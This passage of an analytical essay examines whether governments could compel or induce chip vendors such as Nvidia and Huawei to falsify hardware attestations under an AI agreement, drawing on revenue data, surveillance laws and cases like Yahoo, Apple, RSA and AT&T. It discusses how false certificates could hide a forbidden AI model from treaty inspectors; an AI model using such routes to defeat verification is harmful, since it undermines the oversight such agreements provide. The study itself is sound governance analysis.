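That same month, the American congressman Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review about a private admission to him by Nvidia's representatives. According to the introduction of Kahan's article, they admitted that Nvidia can track where its AI chips are, but the body of the article makes the much weaker claim that Nvidia could install a system for doing so. Either version contrasts with the position of the American chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs. In March the association had called the location requirements in a proposed law unworkable.

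Foster is an interested party, since he helped introduce the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory. But the weaker claim fits what Nvidia itself has said. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, quotes the company as calling software for location checks "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia's public denial of backdoors would be consistent with a location check that customers choose to install, but not with a hidden one.

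Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Customers can choose whether to install it. It relies on the GPU's confidential-computing features, which would also sign reports under an AI agreement.

This makes part of the Chinese accusation seem more plausible, because the regulator had claimed that Nvidia had tracking technology, but it isn't evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. It could also make Chinese officials less willing to rely on attestation if the United States uses the same features to enforce its export rules.

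### What Nvidia still has to lose in China

China's share of Nvidia's revenue has fallen by about two-thirds since early 2024. The table's yearly figures come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, an extract from Nvidia's accounts, and the last row comes from Nvidia's report for the quarter to July 2026.

| Period | Total revenue | From customers based in China | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
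| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $177.8 billion | $12.4 billion | 7% |

These figures are based on where customers are headquartered, but the chips may go elsewhere. In the quarter to July 2026, customers based in China (including Hong Kong) spent $7.9 billion with Nvidia, while H200 shipments to China brought in less than $0.9 billion. So at least $7 billion came from other sales, which could include gaming chips and equipment for Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

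Nvidia still has business that Beijing could threaten. If it earns its usual operating margin of about 66% on these customers, it makes about $16 billion a year in profit from them. At a 10% discount rate, that profit would be worth about $164 billion today if it lasted forever. China could probably take away far less than that, because Beijing may not control purchases for data centres abroad and Nvidia could sell many of the same chips to other buyers.

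Nvidia has almost no AI chip sales left to lose in China. It forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that this assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China. A Chinese threat to stop buying those chips would therefore not worry Nvidia.

China has also penalised Nvidia for openly obeying its home government. China's antitrust regulator reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions China set for its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. According to Game Industry Library (2026), the offence was supplying China with weaker products to comply with American export controls.

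A penalty deters complicity only if an honest vendor can expect to avoid it. Nvidia has been accused without published evidence, has received an antitrust finding for obeying a public law, and has lost the Chinese market for largely political reasons. The company could reasonably conclude that its honesty has little effect on its sales there. To use its market as a deterrent, Beijing would first have to let Nvidia back in, and Washington would have to let Nvidia sell.

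An American government relying on Chinese chips would have even less commercial leverage. Huawei sells its Ascend AI chips mainly in China, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using them could break American export rules. Huawei could lose customers in other countries if it helped Beijing cheat, but it has few American AI chip sales to protect. Its main customers are Chinese companies and public bodies, which would find it hard to leave over something their own government had requested.

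### Where other customers could go

Nvidia's business outside China has grown so fast that the lost sales are hardly visible in its total revenue. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and an operating profit of $77.5 billion. At that rate, permanently losing a tenth of its profit would cost the company about $31 billion a year, worth about $310 billion today at a 10% discount rate. So even a limited reaction by customers could seriously deter a vendor that thought discovery was reasonably likely and could not replace the customers who left.

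Nvidia could probably replace lost customers at the moment. It said in its report for the quarter to July that it could not get enough supplies to meet demand, so if one cloud company cancelled an order out of distrust, another would probably take the chips. The threat of losing customers would be a stronger deterrent in a slump, when a cancelled order would leave Nvidia with unsold stock. Nvidia has become more exposed to that risk because its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter.

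Nvidia's customers have alternatives. AMD sells competing GPUs, and Google and Amazon design AI chips that customers can rent through their clouds. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to use six gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips. Large AI companies can therefore move some of their work away from Nvidia, but they would have to adapt software written for its products and wait for the other vendors to make enough chips.

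All of those vendors are American, so a customer who left Nvidia because it had secretly helped the US government would still be buying from a company subject to US law. CSIS expects suppliers in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit if buyers want more neutral chips, but none of these countries has a vendor that could replace Nvidia at close to its present scale. For many buyers, the only large non-American alternative would be a Chinese vendor, which might secretly help the Chinese government in the same way.

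Long commitments also make it harder for some customers to leave. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the lease and power payments for a data-centre campus in Ohio, up to $105 billion. OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years, and with limited exceptions the campus will contain only Nvidia's computing equipment. The guarantee also gives Nvidia a large stake in OpenAI's success, somewhat like the collateral in Klein and Leffler's model. But Nvidia would lose that stake if OpenAI failed to pay, and a false certificate in a government data centre would not cause OpenAI to miss its payments.

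## Whether the law lets a vendor refuse

A vendor that would lose hundreds of billions of dollars if its customers left may still have to help its government, because the government can order it to. A company can refuse and pay a fixed fine, but it has much less choice if a court can keep raising the fine until it complies, or if its managers could go to prison.

Lawmakers designed most of the relevant powers for getting information from telephone and internet companies. No American power clearly covers a demand that a vendor certify a false report to a foreign government, and no court has publicly ruled on such a demand. British law comes closer to covering one, but only for a narrow group of companies. Chinese law is broad enough to cover almost any demand.

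| Power | Who must obey | If the recipient refuses | May the recipient talk about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 directive (US) | Electronic communication service providers | Court order, then contempt | No |
| National security letter (US) | Communication providers, banks, credit agencies | Court order, then contempt | Not if the FBI imposes a gag |
| All Writs Act order (US) | Anyone whose help a court needs in a case before it | Contempt | Yes, unless the court seals the case |
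| Defense Production Act order (US) | Any company able to fill the order | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | Usually, unless the work is classified |
| National Intelligence Law (China) | Every organisation and citizen | Up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution | No |
| Vulnerability rule (China) | Makers of hardware and software | Fines | Not to foreigners before publication, except the product's maker |
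| Technical capability notice (UK) | Telecoms operators, including some abroad | Injunction | Only with permission |
| National security notice (UK) | Telecoms operators in the UK | Injunction | Only with permission |

### American powers

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A special court approves the procedures once a year, and the agencies then choose the targets themselves. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government sends companies directives, in which it can demand "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition".

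Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey a Section 702 directive. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the term already covered telephone companies, messaging services and businesses that sell computer storage or processing to the public. In 2024 Congress added "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that may carry or store communications. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States*, exempts places such as homes and restaurants. It also covers a provider's officers, employees and custodians, so a directive could in principle go to the engineer who looks after the keys.

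The Senate Intelligence Committee called the change a "technical modification" in its *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), but critics said the new wording could reach almost any business with a router. The Record reported that the committee later voted unanimously to narrow the wording, but that the House committee left it unchanged (*No FISA fix in annual intelligence policy bill approved by House panel*). The campaign group Restore the Fourth says the definition's scope is now narrower but still classified. A rival government therefore cannot learn from public sources which companies the United States believes it can compel.

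Nvidia probably counts as a provider for some of its business, since it streams games from its own data centres, but it is less clear whether that would oblige it to help with its chips. A more basic obstacle is that a section 702 directive has to serve the collection of foreigners' communications. If the American government wanted to hide a forbidden AI model from Chinese inspectors, it would not be collecting anything, so section 702 would seem to give it no power to demand a false certificate.

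The inspectors' test questions are different because intercepting them would mean collecting foreigners' communications. Suppose a Chinese institute sends secret questions from Beijing to an enclave on an American machine. A false certificate could trick the institute's computers into sending them to a machine that American intelligence can read. The government could argue that the certificate was "assistance necessary" for the collection. A vendor could reply that Congress meant access to data, not active deception. In answers to Senator Ron Wyden that became public in 2017, the government said it had not so far asked the court to make a provider alter its encryption. There is no published ruling on whether it could.

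Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but it still binds companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives stay in force until they expire and the court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying one. Companies also keep their protection from lawsuits. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that the court's latest approval allows collection until 17 March 2027. McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reports that some lawmakers worried companies would use the lapse to resist, but people on all sides expected such challenges to fail. In mid-November Congress had still not decided whether to renew the power through the annual defence bill.

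If Congress lets it lapse, the government will need a separate court order for each target under an older part of the Act. That part may be more likely to cover a chip vendor, because an order can require help from a telephone company, a landlord or any "other specified person", though the order must still concern surveillance.

National security letters are much narrower. They cover only records, such as a telephone customer's name and billing history, so the FBI could not use one to make a vendor sign anything. The FBI can send a letter without asking a judge first, and can forbid the recipient to mention it if a senior official certifies that disclosure could do harm. The recipient can ask a court to review the gag.

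The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it was and whether the FBI could manage without its help. Courts can order many kinds of help under the Act, but only to assist a case, such as a search warrant, and deceiving a treaty partner does not qualify.

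Under the Defense Production Act, the President can require companies to accept orders that promote national defence and to fill them before any others. Of the American powers, this one fits a chip vendor best, because it concerns goods and covers any company able to supply them. The government could order a hundred GPUs and specify in the contract which keys the vendor must certify. The vendor would answer that it does not sell false certificates, and the Act's regulations allow a supplier to reject an order for something it does not supply. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act can be used to make a company produce something new. A company that obeyed would have some protection even if the order was unlawful, since the U.S. Code (2023) includes a section on liability for complying with invalid regulations.

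A government might also demand the vendor's signing key and write the false certificates itself. Lavabit, a small encrypted email service that Edward Snowden used, faced a similar demand. In 2013 a federal court ordered its owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private keys that protected the connections of all its roughly 400,000 users. Levison supplied them as eleven pages of tiny print. The court fined Lavabit $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy, which he did as he closed the business. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014, but it did not decide whether the government could demand the keys, because Levison had not raised his objections properly in the lower court.

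A vendor's best constitutional argument would probably be that the government cannot make it lie. American courts have often refused to let the government force people to express a message they reject. Some companies have relied on a version of this argument by regularly publishing a statement that they have received no secret orders, which they can leave out as a warning if they receive one. Civil-liberties lawyers argue that the government cannot compel a company to keep publishing such a statement once it is false, but no court has publicly ruled on the question.

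### Chinese powers

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law" and to keep any secrets they learn in doing so. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation". The Chinese verb translated here as "ask for", *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "require". People who obstruct intelligence work face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

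These articles do not limit the help to communications data or to particular industries. A demand that Huawei certify a false report would easily fall within their wording if it counted as intelligence work.

In 2018 Huawei's lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued, in an opinion that Huawei submitted to American regulators, that Chinese law gave the government no power to make the company plant backdoors. They relied partly on the phrase "in accordance with law" and on a neighbouring article that protects companies' rights. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether anything stops the government from ignoring it. A Chinese company cannot expect an independent court to side with it against the security services.

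Clarke's point is persuasive, and it applies to Ren Zhengfei's promise to refuse a backdoor even if the law required one. But American officials should not rely too much on the text of Article 7 either. If the Chinese government could compel Huawei even without the law, and the courts could not stop it, then repealing the law would not make Huawei's attestations more trustworthy.

Since September 2021, a second Chinese rule has required companies that make hardware or software in China to report any security flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. They must also fix the flaw promptly, so the rule does not require a vendor to delay, but it gives the state advance notice of nearly every flaw. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, found that the reports reach organisations that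 work with China's civilian intelligence agency. The European Union has imposed a similar duty since September 2026, but only for flaws that attackers are already using.

The ministry takes early reporting seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, software that runs on servers all over the world, and told the volunteers who maintain it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the business for six months because the business had not told the government first.

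Under an AI agreement, a Chinese vendor could therefore do everything properly, with nobody there agreeing to deceive anyone, and still give its government a way to cheat. Chinese agencies could exploit the flaw on their own machines until the rival government's verifiers learned of it.

### British powers

Britain matters here mainly because it provides the best recent evidence on how a large vendor reacts to a secret order, rather than because it makes AI chips. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice requiring it to maintain the ability to help with warrants. The notice can include obligations about "the removal by a relevant operator of electronic protection" that the operator has applied. A senior judge, the Judicial Commissioner, has to approve it. The government can also give a notice to a company abroad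 and require it to act abroad.

The recipient must comply, and neither the company nor its employees may reveal the notice's existence without the minister's permission. Under section 255 of the Act, a notice now expires after two years unless the government renews it.

The company can ask the minister to review a notice and need not obey it during the review, but it must not change its services in that time in a way that would make it less able to help. A vendor that objected to a notice therefore could not respond by quickly improving its security.

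These notices exist to support warrants for information, so they have the same gap as section 702. National security notices, which are also in Part 9 of the Act, are wider. They can require an operator "to carry out any conduct" to help an intelligence service do something it may lawfully do, and the law then treats that conduct as "lawful for all purposes". That wording could cover a false certificate. But the notices bind only telecommunications operators in the United Kingdom. A company that only designs chips is probably not one, though it might be if it also ran an online service for checking attestations.

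### A law written for chips

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" as anything from software or hardware to periodic inspections of the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and have up to a year after the law passed to impose the requirement.

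The toughest option would make a chip respond to signals from known locations, so that the delay in its response shows roughly where it is. Companies might instead have to state in writing where their chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The bill's central requirement is location verification, and it does not call for a kill switch. The version Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025 came closer, because it would have required the government to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include switching them off. That provision only called for a study, but it helps explain why Nvidia so firmly denied that summer that its chips had kill switches.

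The bill would not require a vendor to deceive anyone. It covers exported chips, whereas a government that wanted to cheat would do so on machines in its own country. The bill could still make Chinese officials more suspicious of American chips, although their engineers would at least know where to look because the law would be public.

In mid-November 2026, negotiators were considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Rehman expected the final text in December.

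### Yahoo in secret

In 2007 Yahoo received directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded section 702. Yahoo refused to obey them because it thought they were unconstitutional. The government went to the surveillance court, which ordered Yahoo to comply in April 2008. Yahoo appealed and asked to delay complying until the appeal was decided, but the court refused. The government then proposed a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Yahoo began complying in May and lost the appeal in August.

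The Protect America Act expired in February 2008, during the case. The court ruled that the directives were still binding and that it could still enforce them, according to a Congressional Research Service account that does not name the company. A provider hoping to escape section 702 because it lapsed in 2026 would have to overcome that precedent.

A steady fine of $250,000 a day would have come to about $91 million a year, little more than 1% of Yahoo's revenue. The doubling would have made refusal impossible. The total would have been about $26 million after four weeks, $446 million after eight and $7.2 billion after twelve. After sixteen weeks it would have been about $115 billion, more than the vendor in the earlier example expected to lose at a 2% yearly chance of discovery. The court never had to decide whether to impose such a fine, but if courts are willing to, almost no commercial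 deterrent is large enough to outweigh it.

Yahoo also got no credit for its resistance at the time. The court published its appeal ruling in January 2009 with the company's name removed. When Snowden's documents came out in 2013, one slide listed Yahoo as a participant in the PRISM programme from March 2008, without mentioning its resistance. The government released most of the case file only in 2014. Customers cannot reward a refusal they do not know about, so a gag removes much of the commercial reason to refuse.

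### Apple and the FBI

Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016 was public from the start. In December 2015 two attackers had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI wanted to open an iPhone that one of them had used. A judge used the All Writs Act to order Apple to write software that would let the FBI try passcodes without limit. An iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed, so the FBI needed Apple to sign the software as well as write it.

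Apple refused. It estimated that the work would take six to ten people up to four weeks, and argued that Congress had never given courts the power to order it. It also said that forcing it to write and sign code would violate its freedom of speech. The Justice Department replied that Apple's refusal appeared to be based on "its concern for its business model and public brand marketing strategy".

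That criticism describes what the argument from reputation predicts. Apple's earlier conduct also fits the argument. According to prosecutors, Apple had helped the authorities get into at least 70 iPhones before it began to object in 2015. By then it was advertising phones whose data it could not read.

In a later filing, the department said it could instead ask for Apple's source code and "private electronic signature", but had not done so because it thought Apple would find that less palatable. The remark should concern a treaty partner, because a government that had a vendor's signing key would not need to ask the vendor to lie.

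A judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request in a drug case that February. In March, the day before the California hearing, the FBI said it might have another way into the phone, and it soon dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on whether the All Writs Act could have forced Apple to sign the software.

### Apple and the British government

Apple's dispute with Britain is closer to what a chip vendor would face, because the order was secret. In February 2025, newspapers reported that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most of a customer's cloud data on the customer's own devices, so that Apple cannot read that data even with a warrant.

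Apple withdrew the feature from new British customers that month rather than announce a weakened version. It said that existing British customers would eventually have to turn the feature off, and it brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. It kept offering the feature everywhere else and said that "we have never built a backdoor or master key to any of our products". Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, observes that Apple seems to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. That is true for British customers, whose cloud data Apple can now hand over, but Apple protected its reputation quite successfully with customers elsewhere.

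The government tried to keep even the existence of the case secret and asked the tribunal not to list the hearing. The tribunal refused in April 2025. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had dropped its demand for Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported a second notice. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) says people believed this notice covered only Britain.

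Apple's first case ended because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. In their judgment of 19 November, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) describe a letter from two members of the US Congress about what Apple could tell its own government. Britain had let Apple brief the US vice-president, the attorney general and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

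The tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The judges found no good reason to keep that fact secret, since "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027.

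A chip vendor could try something similar under an AI agreement. If it could not refuse an order to falsify attestations, it could stop offering attestation in its home country. The rival government would notice at once and know not to rely on the machines there. The withdrawal would be a very useful warning, and the vendor could perhaps give it without breaking a gag order. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore try to forbid such withdrawals, as British law already does while a notice is under review.

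### The refusals nobody hears about

These cases support the fairly optimistic view that companies resist orders that would damage what they sell. Apple fought to protect a feature it advertised. Telephone companies, which had never marketed their service as private, cooperated with the NSA for years. A chip vendor that sells confidential computing is more like Apple, because its customers pay for the promise that nobody can interfere with the enclave.

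But public cases overrepresent resistance, because a company that fights a secret order may eventually leave a public record, while one that obeys leaves none. Suppose a hundred companies receive secret orders, ninety obey, ten fight, and half of the fights become public. Outsiders would see five companies, all of which resisted, even though 90% of the companies that received orders obeyed.

Some evidence suggests that far more companies comply with government orders than challenge them. From 2006, the surveillance court's orders made telephone companies hand over records of nearly all their customers' calls. After Snowden's disclosures, Judge Claire Eagan of that court wrote that no company that received such an order had ever challenged it, although the law gave them a procedure for doing so.

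In 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software the year before to search all its customers' incoming email for the US government. Yahoo's security team found the program and at first thought that hackers had installed it. Yahoo had fought hardest of any company in 2008, but according to Reuters, its executives decided not to fight this time, partly because they expected to lose, and the head of security resigned. Yahoo called the report misleading.

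Even after a dispute reaches court, the British government can withdraw or settle the case to avoid confirming a notice. Martin notes that the British tribunal recognised this option. The tribunal confirmed Apple's notice mainly because so many officials had already talked about it, and the tribunal inferred that the government had authorised some of those conversations. A vendor whose order had not been reported in the press would have had a much weaker case for openness.

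The sample is also biased in the other direction, because a company that refuses in private may persuade the government to drop the request before there is anything to report. Nobody knows how common that is. Large companies sometimes resist secret orders, at considerable expense, but the known cases are little help in estimating how often they obey. Those cases all concerned the companies' own customers, and no company is known to have refused because its help would deceive a foreign state.

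### How compulsion weakens the deterrent

Compulsion raises C, the cost of refusing, through fines, lawyers' fees and the threat of prison. It also lowers L, the business the vendor would lose if its help came out, because the vendor can say it had no choice, and customers may forgive it for obeying a court even if they would never forgive it for helping voluntarily.

The table shows both effects on the vendor in the earlier example, assuming that a legal order adds $20 billion to the cost of refusing and that the excuse would save half of the business. Both figures are invented.

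| Situation | Business at stake (L) | Offer plus cost of refusing (B + C) | Yearly chance of discovery needed for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal order | $500 billion | $20 billion | 0.42% |
| Higher cost of refusing | $500 billion | $40 billion | 0.87% |
| A good excuse | $250 billion | $20 billion | 0.87% |
| Both | $250 billion | $40 billion | 1.9% |

Each effect roughly doubles the chance of discovery needed to deter the vendor, and together they more than quadruple it. If C can grow without limit, as it would have under the fines proposed against Yahoo, no chance of discovery is high enough to deter the vendor.

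Legislators can strengthen the excuse afterwards. In 2008, Congress protected telephone companies from lawsuits that customers had brought after the companies' secret help with surveillance became public. The U.S. Code gives similar protection to companies that help under a written certification or a section 702 directive.

It is harder to say how well customers accept the excuse that the law left a vendor no choice. Yahoo's Chinese business gave the authorities information about a journalist, Shi Tao, who was then sentenced to ten years in prison. Yahoo said that its staff had to obey Chinese law, but its chief executive had to apologise at a congressional hearing in November 2007, where the committee's chairman called the company's executives moral pygmies. Yahoo also settled a lawsuit by Shi's family. But a foreign government that lost track of some GPUs would get less sympathy than a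 jailed journalist whose mother attended the hearing.

Formal orders are risky for a government that wants to cheat, because they involve lawyers and usually a judge, and they produce a document that can leak. British notices, for example, have to be in writing. The first of Snowden's disclosures was a secret court order to the telephone company Verizon, which the Guardian published less than six weeks after the judge signed it. A similar leak from a chip vendor would leave little doubt about intent. A government that saw this risk might prefer to ask the vendor informally.

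## Payments, political pressure and the people who decide

An informal request goes to particular people, who may have reasons of their own for agreeing to it. The argument from reputation assumes that whoever decides to help the government would also bear the loss if the help became public. A vendor's shareholders might lose hundreds of billions of dollars, but the person who agrees might be the head of a small division, a chief executive near retirement or an engineer who manages signing keys.

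### Ten million dollars for RSA

RSA's toolkit used the NSA's weak random-number generator by default. Menn (2013) reported in the Reuters article *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to set that default, citing two people familiar with the contract. The payment was about 3% of RSA's annual revenue of roughly $310 million, but more than a third of what the division that made the toolkit had earned in the previous year. The contract could greatly improve the results of that division's managers, while any loss of trust would hurt all of RSA. Former employees told Reuters that nobody raised an alarm because business managers had handled the deal rather than technical staff.

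In the 1990s RSA helped lead the campaign against the Clipper Chip, which Nvidia cites in its statement against backdoors. Many of the dozen current and former RSA employees Menn interviewed thought the company had changed because it no longer sold mainly cryptography.

RSA denied ever making a contract with the intention of weakening its products. It said it chose the generator in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption. Several of Menn's sources partly supported this account, saying that NSA officials had presented the generator as an advance and hidden what they could do with it. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, thinks RSA probably did not know about the flaw when it signed. RSA's later behaviour is harder to excuse, because it kept the generator as the default until 2013 even though researchers had shown in 2007 that it could contain a backdoor.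 RSA said it had relied on the American standards agency to settle the matter, but the agency had never recommended a default.

The default setting is established, but reports of the payment come from unnamed sources, and RSA's intentions remain disputed. If RSA was telling the truth, concern for its reputation could not have deterred it in 2004, because nobody there knew its reputation was at risk. A chip vendor that accepted a bad design in good faith could harm a rival government in the same way.

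### Telephone companies that volunteered

In August 2013 the Washington Post described a secret NSA budget to pay American companies for access to their networks. The programme cost $278 million a year, according to Nextgov's *The NSA Pays Some American Companies for Network Access* (2013), and the budget did not name the companies. As emptywheel's *Hundreds of Millions Lubricate the Telecoms* points out, the money could also cover equipment and leased circuits, so it is unclear how much of it was profit.

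Leaked documents point to AT&T as the NSA's most helpful partner. Scientific American's *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"*, a reprint of an investigation by ProPublica and the New York Times, reports that the agency spent $188.9 million on its programme with AT&T in 2011. That was about 0.15% of AT&T's revenue, so the money probably does not explain the help. One document reminded NSA staff to be polite when visiting AT&T because "This is a partnership, not a contractual relationship."

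The documents refer to the partner by a code name, but the journalists identified it as AT&T by matching details such as the repair date of an undersea cable, and several former intelligence officials confirmed this. AT&T would not discuss the documents. Its spokesman said it voluntarily gave investigators information only when someone's life was in danger and time was short.

Companies gave much of the help voluntarily, according to intelligence officials. American wiretapping law does not cover emails between foreigners abroad, so companies handed these over without a court order. By 2013 the AT&T programme was processing 60 million of these emails a day. This case is closer to helping a government cheat on a treaty than the cases about customers' data at home are, because foreigners bore the harm and no court had compelled the company.

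Patriotism is one plausible motive. AT&T seems to have begun handing over calls and emails within days of the start of a secret National Security Agency surveillance programme in October 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks. It also had commercial reasons to please the agency, which had given it a computer contract worth nearly $1 billion in 1985. The documents do not show how much each motive mattered, and the managers involved may not have distinguished between them.

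When the surveillance became public, customers sued AT&T, Verizon and other companies, and the courts combined 33 of the lawsuits, according to the Associated Press (2011). Congress ended them with a law passed in 2008. It let the attorney general certify that the president had authorised a company's help after the attacks and that officials had told the company in writing that the help was lawful. A judge then had to dismiss the lawsuit if "substantial evidence" supported the certificate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* explains. An appeals court upheld the law in December 2011, according to JURIST's *US appeals court upholds telecom company immunity law* (2011).

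The companies could not have counted on this protection in 2001. A chip vendor today could reasonably hope for something similar, which makes an informal request safer to accept. But Congress cannot stop lawsuits in other countries or make foreign customers forgive the vendor.

### Licences and shares

A government does not have to pay a company that constantly needs its permission. Washington stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China and let them resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from their licensed sales to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, puts Nvidia's licensed sales at $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026. The 25% tariff on H200s bound for China would therefore have raised about $600 million.

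Officials also have some discretion over how fast they grant licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. If that is right, he could presumably have slowed the approvals too.

Export licences for China give the US government little leverage over Nvidia now that the company has stopped shipping H200s there. According to Reuters, about 600,000 of the chips were already waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld its own approval. But customers based outside both the United States and China provided about 23% of Nvidia's revenue, or roughly $41 billion, in the six months to July 2026. Some sales to such customers, including those in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have also needed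 licences. By reviewing applications slowly, the government could cost Nvidia billions of dollars without issuing an order that could leak.

Such pressure can fall on a company and its chief executive together, as it did at Intel. In August 2025 President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over alleged ties to China. Trump dropped the demand after Tan professed his allegiance to the United States in a public letter and visited the White House, according to Fortune (2025). Later that month Intel agreed to give the government a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion. The Washington Times (2025) reported that all the money came from awards Intel had already won, including $3.2 billion from a military chip programme.

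Court documents that became public in November 2026 suggest that Intel had little choice about giving the government a 10% stake. The title of Stan (2026), *'Rejection will have consequences'*, comes from the Commerce Department's push for the shares. The documents are from a shareholder's lawsuit against Intel's board and the department, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

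The shares give the government little formal control over Intel. Intel said the government would have no board seat or special right to information, and would vote with the board on most matters, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) valued the shares at about $24 billion in early November, so the government would lose $2.4 billion if a scandal cut Intel's value by a tenth. That loss probably would not stop a state that thought secret AI development was vital to its security. Officials are also considering a stake in Nvidia, but had not proposed it to the company by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal*.

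The Chinese state is closer to its chip makers. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's AI chips, has state-owned companies and a national investment fund among its largest shareholders. Huawei says its employees own it. Donald Clarke and Christopher Balding argued in 2019 that the employees have only a contractual right to share in the profits, and that a trade union committee, which may answer to the state, holds nearly all the shares. Huawei disputes this.

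Beijing also controls how much foreign competition these companies face. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese chips were taking over the home market while officials approved Nvidia's imports case by case. A Chinese vendor that refused a government request could lose its protection from foreign competition, even if the government held none of its shares.

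### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs. American officials suspect that one of the women, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, has ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the company did not intend to bring Huang back, but six days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

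NVIDIA said that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. Trump, who had publicly urged the board to reinstate Huang, claimed credit. His communications director told Newsweek that the president was "totally involved" (Mollman, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). Huang later testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

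Those facts come from Nvidia, the White House and Huang's testimony. The claim that Trump joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang comes from a single unnamed source quoted by the news site Semafor. There is no public evidence that anyone asked Nvidia for something in return.

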